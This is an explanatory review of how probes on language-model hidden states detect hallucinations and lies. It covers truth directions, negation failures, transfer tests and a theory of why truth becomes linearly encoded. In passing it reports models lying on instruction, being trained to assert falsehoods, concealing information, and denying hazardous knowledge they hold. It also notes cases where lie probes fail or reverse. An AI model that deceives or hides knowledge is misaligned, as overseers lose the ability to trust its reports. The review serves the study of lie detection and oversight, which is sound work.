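# Do hallucination probes and lie probes read the same thing? How language models internally represent truth and correctness

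## Two lines of research on the same hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these hidden states whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Some want to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but wrong answers given with no apparent purpose, while others want to catch lies, which are answers that contradict what the model says under neutral conditions. The two groups use nearly the same tools and report nearly the same findings, but it is an open question whether their probes detect one internal property or several that usually occur together.

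### Layers, tokens and probes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, describes how a stack of layers enriches these vectors step by step with information from neighbouring tokens. Each layer has two working parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. For a single token, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the update at layer l as

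hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream, and most probes read it. In the older 7-billion-parameter models that appear below, it holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers, so anyone building a probe has to pick a layer and a token. The last token of a statement or answer is a common pick. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole sentence.

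The most common probe is logistic regression. Given a hidden state h, it computes

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The trainer chooses whether the label y = 1 means "true", "hallucinated" or "lie". Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The boundary between the two classes is the flat surface w·h + b = 0. When such a surface divides the classes, researchers call them linearly separable, and when the classes are true and false statements, they call the direction of w a truth direction.

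An even simpler probe needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of each class and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The mean shift w is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe classifies a hidden state h by comparing w·h with a threshold. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) test this "mass-mean" probe alongside logistic regression in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Logistic regression may also put weight on the second coordinate if that helps cancel noise the two coordinates share, so the two methods can find different directions in the same data.

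The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a lie probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing every ranking would give 1/6, so a probe with an AUROC near 0 separates the classes very well but ranks them in the wrong order.

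### One false sentence, four properties

The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, because the capital is Canberra. A probe that flags it could be tracking the truth of a text the model reads, which doesn't depend on whether an experimenter or the model wrote it. It could be tracking the correctness of the model's answer, which exists only if the model was answering a question. It could be tracking a mismatch with the model's belief, where "belief" is shorthand for the answer the model gives consistently when it has no instruction or incentive to say otherwise. Or it could be tracking an intent to mislead, meaning that the model produces the sentence to make someone accept it. The table shows how these four properties differ.

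| What happens | Own answer | Belief | Intent to mislead | Hallucination? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the sentence in a prompt | none | Canberra | no | no | no |
| It answers "Sydney", as it always does | incorrect | Sydney | no | yes | no |
| It answers "Sydney" through an unlucky random choice of word | incorrect | Canberra | no | yes | only if belief alone decides |
| It answers "Sydney" because the user asked for a lie | incorrect | Canberra | doubtful | depends on the definition | yes if belief alone decides |
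| It answers "Sydney" to beat the user in a quiz | incorrect | Canberra | yes | depends on the definition | yes |
| It answers "Canberra" to mislead the user | correct | Sydney | yes | no | only if a lie may be true |

Hallucinations and lies typically both give an incorrect answer. They differ in what the model believes, and a lie in the everyday sense also requires intent. A probe that tracks only whether the text is false will flag all of the first five rows, including the one in which the model makes no claim.

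Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, note that people sometimes call a model's confident falsehoods lies and sometimes call them hallucinations. Technical definitions of hallucination vary too. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation it came to cover anything the document does not support, even if true. It later widened to include factual errors in general. If a document gives Australia's capital as Sydney and a model's summary gives it as Canberra, the summary contains a hallucination under the summarisation definition but is correct under the later one.

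Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by specifying in advance a reference world, such as the document or the real world, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Taken literally, this formal definition counts a deliberate lie as a hallucination because it does not mention belief. Their informal definition, an inaccurate internal model of the world, would exclude lies told by a model whose internal picture of the world is accurate. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that, without an agreed definition, lies can be treated either as a subclass of hallucinations or as a separate category.

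The traditional philosophical definition of lying is stricter than any used in the probing literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies by this definition when he invents a hiding place to mislead his interrogators and, by bad luck, names the right one.

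Researchers who study lying in language models mostly keep the condition that the speaker believes the statement is false, add that it must actually be false, and drop the intent to deceive. Pacchiardi and colleagues define a lie as a wrong answer to a question the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require a false statement that the model believes to be false, and acknowledge that everyday usage normally adds intent to deceive. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, judge whether a statement is a lie by what the default assistant believes, where the default assistant is the character a chat model adopts without special instructions. By their definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it denies the Moon landing, even if the denial fits the role. Their reason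 is practical, since the user sees the same falsehood either way.

EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, objects to leaving intent out. One response that a benchmark labels as a lie states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, which could not mislead anyone. The objection is fair as a point about the word "lie", but intent is hard to establish in a model. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out for that reason. It borrows a functional definition from research on animals, in which deception is a misrepresentation that brings about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Deception is also broader than lying. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that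 a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A detector that scores only assertions will miss this kind of deception.

Belief is only slightly easier to measure than intent. Pacchiardi and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly when it always takes its most probable next word. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers under the default assistant prompt and discard questions where the answers depart from the facts. Both procedures work for lies induced by a prompt but fail for models trained to say false things. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, it may have come to believe the new claim, or it may have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. It would be lying only in the first case. To prove which case applies, an experimenter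 needs evidence about the model's belief that does not depend on what it openly claims, and obtaining that evidence is already a form of lie detection.

### A common ancestor

Both lines cite the same early paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which studied whether hidden states reveal that a statement is false. Azaria and Mitchell expected this because a model needs the information to continue a text well. For example, a correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" but not "The Earth orbits the sun". Despite the paper's title, their experiments never asked or induced a model to lie. Azaria and Mitchell also distinguished their topic from hallucination, which at the time mostly meant output that a given source did not support.

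Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they took a table of properties, wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people then checked. They fed each sentence to two models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, and recorded the hidden state at five of the 32 layers. Their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Because this network is nonlinear, its success alone does not show that a flat surface separates true from false.

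SAPLMA was tested on each of six topics after training on the other five. With equal numbers of true and false sentences, its average accuracy reached 71% for OPT-6.7b at layer 20 and 83% for LLAMA2-7b at layer 16. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With LLAMA2-7b's best layer, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. SAPLMA's scores did not simply follow the probability the model assigned to a sentence. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", while SAPLMA gave the first a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

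These results are for supplied text, which the experimenters wrote, and results on the model's own output were weaker. OPT-6.7b generated 245 factual sentences, which three people then checked. SAPLMA, trained on the full supplied dataset, classified 60% of them correctly from layer 20 and 64% from layer 28, the best layer here. Part of the problem was the cut-off, since the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 0.76 at layer 28, and a cut-off chosen on separate sentences raised accuracy there to 71%. Still, accuracy was lower when the model wrote the sentences than when it read them, and the best layer was different. The experimenters had no explanation for the change in layer.

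Later researchers took this work in two directions. In hallucination research, SAPLMA became a standard baseline. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which covers several languages, and *EnsemHalDet* (2026), which covers models that also take images, both compare their detectors with it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) applies SAPLMA-style linear and neural probes to every layer of three small chat models. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses a version of the classifier with two hidden layers instead of three, takes its input from the model's final layer by default, and treats "hallucination" as the positive label. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests, the final layer did nearly as well as the best layer on the model's own output but did worst on supplied text, so the final-layer default suits the model's own output better.

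Lie research mostly reused the sentences from the dataset. Von Klinski and colleagues describe two well-known lie and deception probes whose builders took true scientific facts from it and placed each one after two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful. The probe then learned to tell the two conditions apart. Every statement in that training set is true, so the label records which instruction was given, not whether the statement is correct. Others interpret the original method differently. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) treats SAPLMA as a test of whether models represent factuality, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat it as a way to measure belief. Researchers have thus used one method and one dataset to study all but the last of the properties in the Sydney example, and arguably that one too.

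### Four agreements and five tests

Both lines of research now report that a linear probe can separate true from false, or correct from incorrect. They find that the signal is clearest in the middle layers and grows with model size or capability, as Cooney and colleagues found for prompted lies across 31 models. They also find that the signal occupies few dimensions, as *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports.

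These agreements could reflect one shared representation, but two distinct properties of a text could also each be linear, low-dimensional and clearest in the model's middle layers. To find out whether two probes read the same thing, researchers have to compare the probes directly, and there are five main ways to do it.

Transfer is the most common test. Researchers train a probe on one dataset, run it unchanged on another, and check whether it still ranks the examples correctly. Success shows that a direction learned from hallucinations, for example, also separates lies from honest answers. It does not show that the direction represents truth, since both datasets may share some other regularity, such as incorrect answers being less probable. Failure is just as ambiguous. Moustafa and colleagues applied probes trained on other material to cases in which a model denies having hazardous knowledge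 that it does have. Logistic regression scored an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. A new probe trained and tested on that dataset reached about 0.95, though the comparison is not exact because this probe read the hidden states after a follow-up question. The hidden states clearly contained information that separated the classes, but the original probe tended to rank them in reverse. EleutherAI found the same kind of reversal in all five linear probes it tested, each of which scored significantly below chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cautions that a score below chance does not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

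One can also compare the directions without new data by measuring the angle between them, usually by its cosine, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so even 0.2 is far more than chance would produce. But the angle can mislead, because a probe's direction is often a mixture. For example, a truth direction learned from affirmative sentences alone mixes truth with polarity, the difference between affirming and negating. Suppose t is a pure truth direction and p a polarity direction, perpendicular and of equal length. Probes along t + p and t − p contain the same amount of truth, yet their cosine is 0. Suppose instead that two probes track different properties, s and t, but both have also picked up a strong confound c from a shared flaw in their training data.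 If s, t and c are perpendicular and of equal length, the directions s + 3c and t + 3c have a cosine of 0.9, which comes entirely from the confound.

Erasure removes a direction from the hidden states. For a direction u of length 1, the edited state is h − (h·u)u, which scores zero along u. The experimenter then trains a new probe for the other property on the edited states. If erasing the truth direction leaves a new lie probe at chance, the erased direction contained the linear information about lying. But if every lie in the dataset is false and every honest reply is true, the two labels coincide, and completely erasing one must remove the other. If the new probe still works, the model may represent two properties, or one property along several directions. Iterative null-space projection, which Moustafa and colleagues include among their methods, addresses the second possibility by repeatedly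 training a linear classifier and projecting out its direction. Each round removes more of the target property, along with any other information that lies in the same direction.

Conflict cases are examples chosen so that two properties a probe might track predict opposite results. Von Klinski and colleagues ask a model for 7 + 6 and require the answer in square brackets, then compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that tracks truth scores "(13)" higher, giving an AUROC near 1, while a probe that tracks obedience to instructions scores "[11]" higher, giving an AUROC near 0. This test separates two named explanations more cleanly than any other in this list, but it cannot rule out explanations that nobody thought to include, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that more of those remain. An AUROC in the middle is also hard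 to interpret, because the probe could be tracking a mixture of both properties or neither.

The tests so far show what a probe can extract, which may differ from what the model uses. Intervention is meant to test what the model uses. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs, h ← h + λv, and observes the output. If a direction found from hallucinations also changes how often the model lies, it affects both behaviours, though possibly through separate mechanisms, for instance by making the model more cautious in general. A direction with no effect at one layer may still carry information that the model uses elsewhere. Strong interventions can also break the model. Huan and colleagues found that models edited this way sometimes refuse to answer or produce gibberish, and they graded gibberish separately because a right-or-wrong score would have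 counted it as a lie.

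## True and false statements: one direction or two

The simplest test of a truth probe uses short factual sentences that the experimenter writes and the model only reads. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such sentences to test whether models in Meta's LLaMA-2 family represent truth along one direction that holds across topics and sentence structures. They use "truth" to mean only the factual correctness of a statement, and exclude correct answers to questions, deception, and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.

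### How Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction

Most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets fill a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "[x] is larger than [y]". Others negate the city and translation sentences with "not", replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city sentences with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models very probably know, so that a weak result would reflect how a model represents truth rather than gaps in its knowledge. They picked each false country as often as it appears in the true sentences, so that the country alone would not hint at whether a sentence was true. China has many large cities, so if they had picked false countries evenly from a list, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true. In the "and" sentences, each half is true with probability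 1/√2, which makes the whole sentence true half the time. They also added three harder test sets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company sentences.

To decide which hidden states to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on two prompts. One ended with "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and the other had "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". They copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far this moved the model's next word from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Hidden states in three places had an effect: over the city name, over the end of the sentence, and over the end of the prompt, where the model's answer forms. They thought the hidden states at the end of the sentence were the most likely to represent whether it was true, so they probed the one over the full stop (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model).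 When probing, they left out "This statement is:", so nothing prompted the model to judge the sentence.

Their main tool was the mean shift, which they named the mass-mean probe. They preferred it to logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates the examples, because that may not be the direction along which the model stores truth. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to a hidden state, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). True statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which gives both true points a score of 1 and both false points a score of −1. The mean shift is (2, 0), which separates the points less well because the true point (−1, −2) scores below the false point (1, 2). But adding (2, 0) to either false point gives the true point with the same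 value of the unrelated feature, which no multiple of (1, −1) does.

When the training and test sentences come from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark recover the lost accuracy with a correction:

p(x) = σ(wᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here w is the mean shift and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹w. On new datasets, the probe uses w alone.

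The probes transferred well between unrelated topics. In the two larger models, every kind of probe trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences classified over 95% of the Spanish translation sentences correctly. Probes trained on city sentences and their negations did better on other datasets than probes trained on city sentences alone, mostly because they classified negated translations more accurately.

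These probes might still be detecting how probable a text is, since "Paris is in France" is both true and easy to predict. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for city sentences and 0.95 for translations. Negation reversed the relationship, with correlations of −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. The resulting probes did well on the affirmative translations but fell below chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated sentences correctly must therefore be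 using something other than probability.

Next they tested whether the models use these directions. A model read two labelled translation sentences and then had to label a third. Meanwhile, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the third sentence, scaled so that it would carry the average false training statement to the average true one on the probe's own scale. They measured the effect as

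(PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", PD⁺ is its average for true sentences, PD⁻ its average for false ones, and PD* its average for false sentences after the edit. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Subtracting the direction from true sentences gives the reverse test. The table shows the effects in the 13-billion-parameter model.

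| Training data | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Mean shift, false to true | Mean shift, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

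The mean shift had much larger effects than logistic regression, as the example with four points would suggest, though the difference was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding "smaller than" sentences made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened the intervention, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. The direction from merely likely text worked nearly as well as some truth directions, even though it is useless for classifying many true and false statements. They suspect this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation sentences. All the sentences in this test were affirmative, so pushing the model towards "probable" should have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". The same intervention on negated sentences would have distinguished the two effects.

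### Why "not" reverses a probe

Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences because classifiers in an earlier study had failed on them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, using three late layers of the model's 60. Classifiers trained on other topics got 81% to 83% of the scientific facts right. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41%, clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. On negated sentences about companies, it was between 43% and 56%.

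Levinstein and Herrmann trained a second set of classifiers on every affirmative dataset, including the facts themselves, and on 550 negated company sentences. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original classifiers had probably found something that happened to coincide with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the shorter version of their paper, lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". More data can eliminate some of these but not all. Training a probe requires sentences that people can label with certainty, which excludes cases like "France is hexagonal". On the remaining sentences, several of these properties agree with truth almost perfectly.

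They also tried a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to make two quantities small:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² and min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the CCS loss makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. In LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann could make both terms small, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, so some property other than truth must also have satisfied the two conditions. CCS worked better when Marks and Tegmark trained it on their cleaner sentences. In the larger models, its accuracy was close to that of their other probes.

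In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure geometrically. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, is a general truth direction that works for affirmative and negated statements alike. The other, t_P, also separates true from false, but its sign depends on polarity. In symbols, a hidden state is approximately

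h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Four sentences about Australia show what follows. Take μ as zero and suppose that t_P is twice as long as t_G and perpendicular to it, so that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The mean shift between the two affirmative sentences then points along (1, 2).

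| Sentence | τ | p | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained on the affirmative pair classifies that pair perfectly but gets both negated sentences wrong. Its training data can't prevent this, because t_G and t_P always change together in affirmative sentences. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences in the training data, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the second coordinate cancels and only the general direction remains.

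In this example, the second coordinate is +2 in both sentences about Canberra and −2 in both about Sydney, so it shows whether the named city goes with "capital of Australia", regardless of what the sentence claims. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they called "close association". Such a feature would also explain why negation reverses both their text-probability probes and Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers.

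How well a probe trained only on affirmative statements handles negated ones depends on the relative lengths of the two directions. If t_G has length a and t_P has length b, a true negated sentence scores a² − b². The probe gets negated sentences backwards when b is larger, performs at chance when the lengths are equal, and still works when a is larger. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements at different depths of one model. The geometry also suggests why 550 negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little, since those sentences made up only about 3% of the training data. With that share, the mean shift in the example moves only from (2, 4) to about (2, 3.7), which still reverses the negated pair. Their classifiers were nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes their result weak evidence against a general truth direction, because the classifiers may have found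 a mixture that contained it.

Bürger and colleagues used this geometry to build a detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), TTPD first subtracts the average hidden state. It then fits the truth labels by least squares to get a truth direction. To get a polarity direction, it fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Finally, it projects each hidden state onto these two directions and trains another logistic regression on the resulting two numbers. The polarity direction separates affirmative from negated sentences whether or not they are true, so it is not the same as t_P.

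The detector classified 94% of simple statements correctly, and the two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Bürger and colleagues also tested the detector on 52 realistic scenarios from Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which LLaMA3-8B itself lies after preliminary context. A summary of *Truth is Universal* gives an accuracy of 95%, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The detector thus transfers from sentences about capitals to very different material, but this does not show that it recognises lying as such, since a probe that detects only falsity would catch these lies too.

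In the discussion below that summary, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture, containing, for example, a component that separates true from false in English and reverses in French. A probe along t_G would then fail on French, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on statements with "not". According to the reply, nobody could rule this out, but the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lie scenarios.

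### A single axis for familiar facts

When every sentence is affirmative, the two directions merge into one line. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured how much of the truth signal lies on such a line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Vicidomini used pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes what the sentences share. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall.

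This calculation does not require knowing which sentence in a pair is true. Swapping the two changes the difference d to −d, but the direction depends only on the sum of the products d·dᵀ, which stays the same. Labels are used only afterwards, to decide which end of the axis means "true" and to score the results. The method still involves some supervision, because someone has to know the facts to write the pairs. It adds to Marks and Tegmark's result by showing that truth was the largest consistent difference between the paired sentences, so it could be found without training a classifier.

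Without a full stop at the end of each sentence, part of the apparent one-dimensional truth signal was the identity of the last word. With the full stop, the last token is identical in both sentences of a pair, so any difference in its hidden state must come from computation inside the model. Without it, the last token is the answer word itself. Across six models, the axis then reached an average AUROC of 0.534 before the first layer had computed anything, when it should have been 0.5. The advantage of a full logistic probe over the axis also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016.

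On 45 pairs of common facts that the model can complete correctly, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 at layer 16, and a logistic probe on the full hidden state reached 0.989. To check that the result did not come from a lucky choice of layer, Vicidomini shuffled the labels within pairs 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. The shuffled runs averaged 0.588, and none matched the real result. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, many of them obscure, the axis scored 0.792 and the full probe 0.854. The model could complete only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts. Mixing in questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, lowered the axis's score to 0.638 but the full probe's only to 0.841.

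Vicidomini tried seven ways of finding a richer structure, including a second dimension, the path of the hidden state across layers, and its length. None improved the AUROC by more than about 0.02. Vicidomini concludes that truth is one-dimensional for known facts and more spread out for unknown ones. The low scores on unfamiliar facts are convincing, but they are weaker evidence about the number of dimensions. A logistic probe also reads a single direction, though a different one, and it may score higher because it cancels unrelated variation, as (1, −1) did in the example with four points. The gap between axis and probe also doesn't follow knowledge very closely. Vicidomini reports that it shrinks within each family of models as the share of known facts rises. In the table of 14 models, however, the larger of the two Granite models has a higher share of known facts and a slightly larger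 gap, and the two Gemma models don't fit the pattern either.

The single axis failed on negated sentences. When fitted to affirmative sentences, it scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. Vicidomini's general direction, t_G, the sum of the affirmative and negated truth directions, scored 0.954 on the negated sentences. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If they are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G in this model, close to the factor of 2 in the Australian example. When Vicidomini gave the method pairs of both polarities without saying which were negated, the dominant axis closely matched t_P, with a cosine of 0.959, and bore little resemblance to t_G. In this model, one direction describes familiar affirmative facts well, but even there the most prominent component may be the association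 between subject and answer.

### Why training would produce a truth direction

Language models are trained to predict the next token whether or not the text is true, and much of their training text contains falsehoods. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tracking truth still helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The paper calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat.

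Their real-text evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked how factual each event is. Of the events labelled as certain, about 2.1% were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. A true sentence such as "The talks did not take place" can contain a certain-false event, so a cluster of these events is not necessarily a cluster of false claims.

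The rest of their argument uses an artificial language. Every training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, for instance "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can compare y with the right answer for x, and so learn whether to expect a correct y′. When there are very many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the average prediction loss on y′ by

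H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a full bit when half of the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer with a single attention layer can make the comparison. Let e stand for a token's input vector and u for the vector that makes the model predict it. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) the subject to which y belongs. After training, the attention layer's value matrix W has approximately this effect:

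W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

All four coefficients are positive. Suppose they all equal 1. For "France Paris", the token "France" contributes minus the input vector for France plus the prediction of Paris. The token "Paris" contributes the opposite, so the sum is zero. For "France Rome", the contributions are minus France, plus a prediction of Paris, plus Italy, minus a prediction of Rome. Nothing cancels, and the sum has length 2. At this stage, false pairs therefore produce longer vectors than true ones, but these vectors point in a different direction for every false pair, so no flat boundary can separate them from the true ones.

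Transformers regularly rescale a hidden state to a standard length, and this normalisation turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can read. Suppose each state also contains a fixed component of length 1, perpendicular to everything else. After "France Paris", the whole vector has length 1, so rescaling leaves the fixed component at 1. After "France Rome", the vector has length √5, so rescaling shrinks the fixed component to about 0.45. A linear probe can separate true from false by reading that component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, a linear separator exists at the first attribute with normalisation but not without it. The rescaling also helps prediction. After a true pair, it raises the score of the memorised answer for the next subject, so the model predicts "Tokyo" after "Japan" with more confidence. After "France Rome Japan", the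 scores for "Paris" and "Tokyo" are tied.

A less restricted version of the model, trained on 512 subjects with 99% true examples, learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe suddenly began to separate true from false, and at about the same time the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false one. A higher share of true examples delayed the second phase, which still occurred at 99.9% but not at 100%. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

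A large model trained on ordinary text shows some of the predicted behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a sentence to complete after either true or false sentences. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding three times the mean shift between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This fits the hypothesis, but it does not show that the large model computes the direction in the same way as the small model, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possible mechanism among several. An earlier proposal held that models learn to recognise truthful and untruthful writers by their style. The artificial language has no style, so style cannot be necessary, though real models could use both mechanisms.

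The small model is much simpler than real facts. Each subject has only one attribute, while a real city has a country, a population and a mayor. No fact follows from another, and the false statements are random, though real ones are often plausible. "True" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a misconception that dominates the data would count as true. If real truth directions work this way, probes that read them would miss a hallucination that repeats a wrong but well-learned association, but would detect a lie that contradicts a well-learned association.

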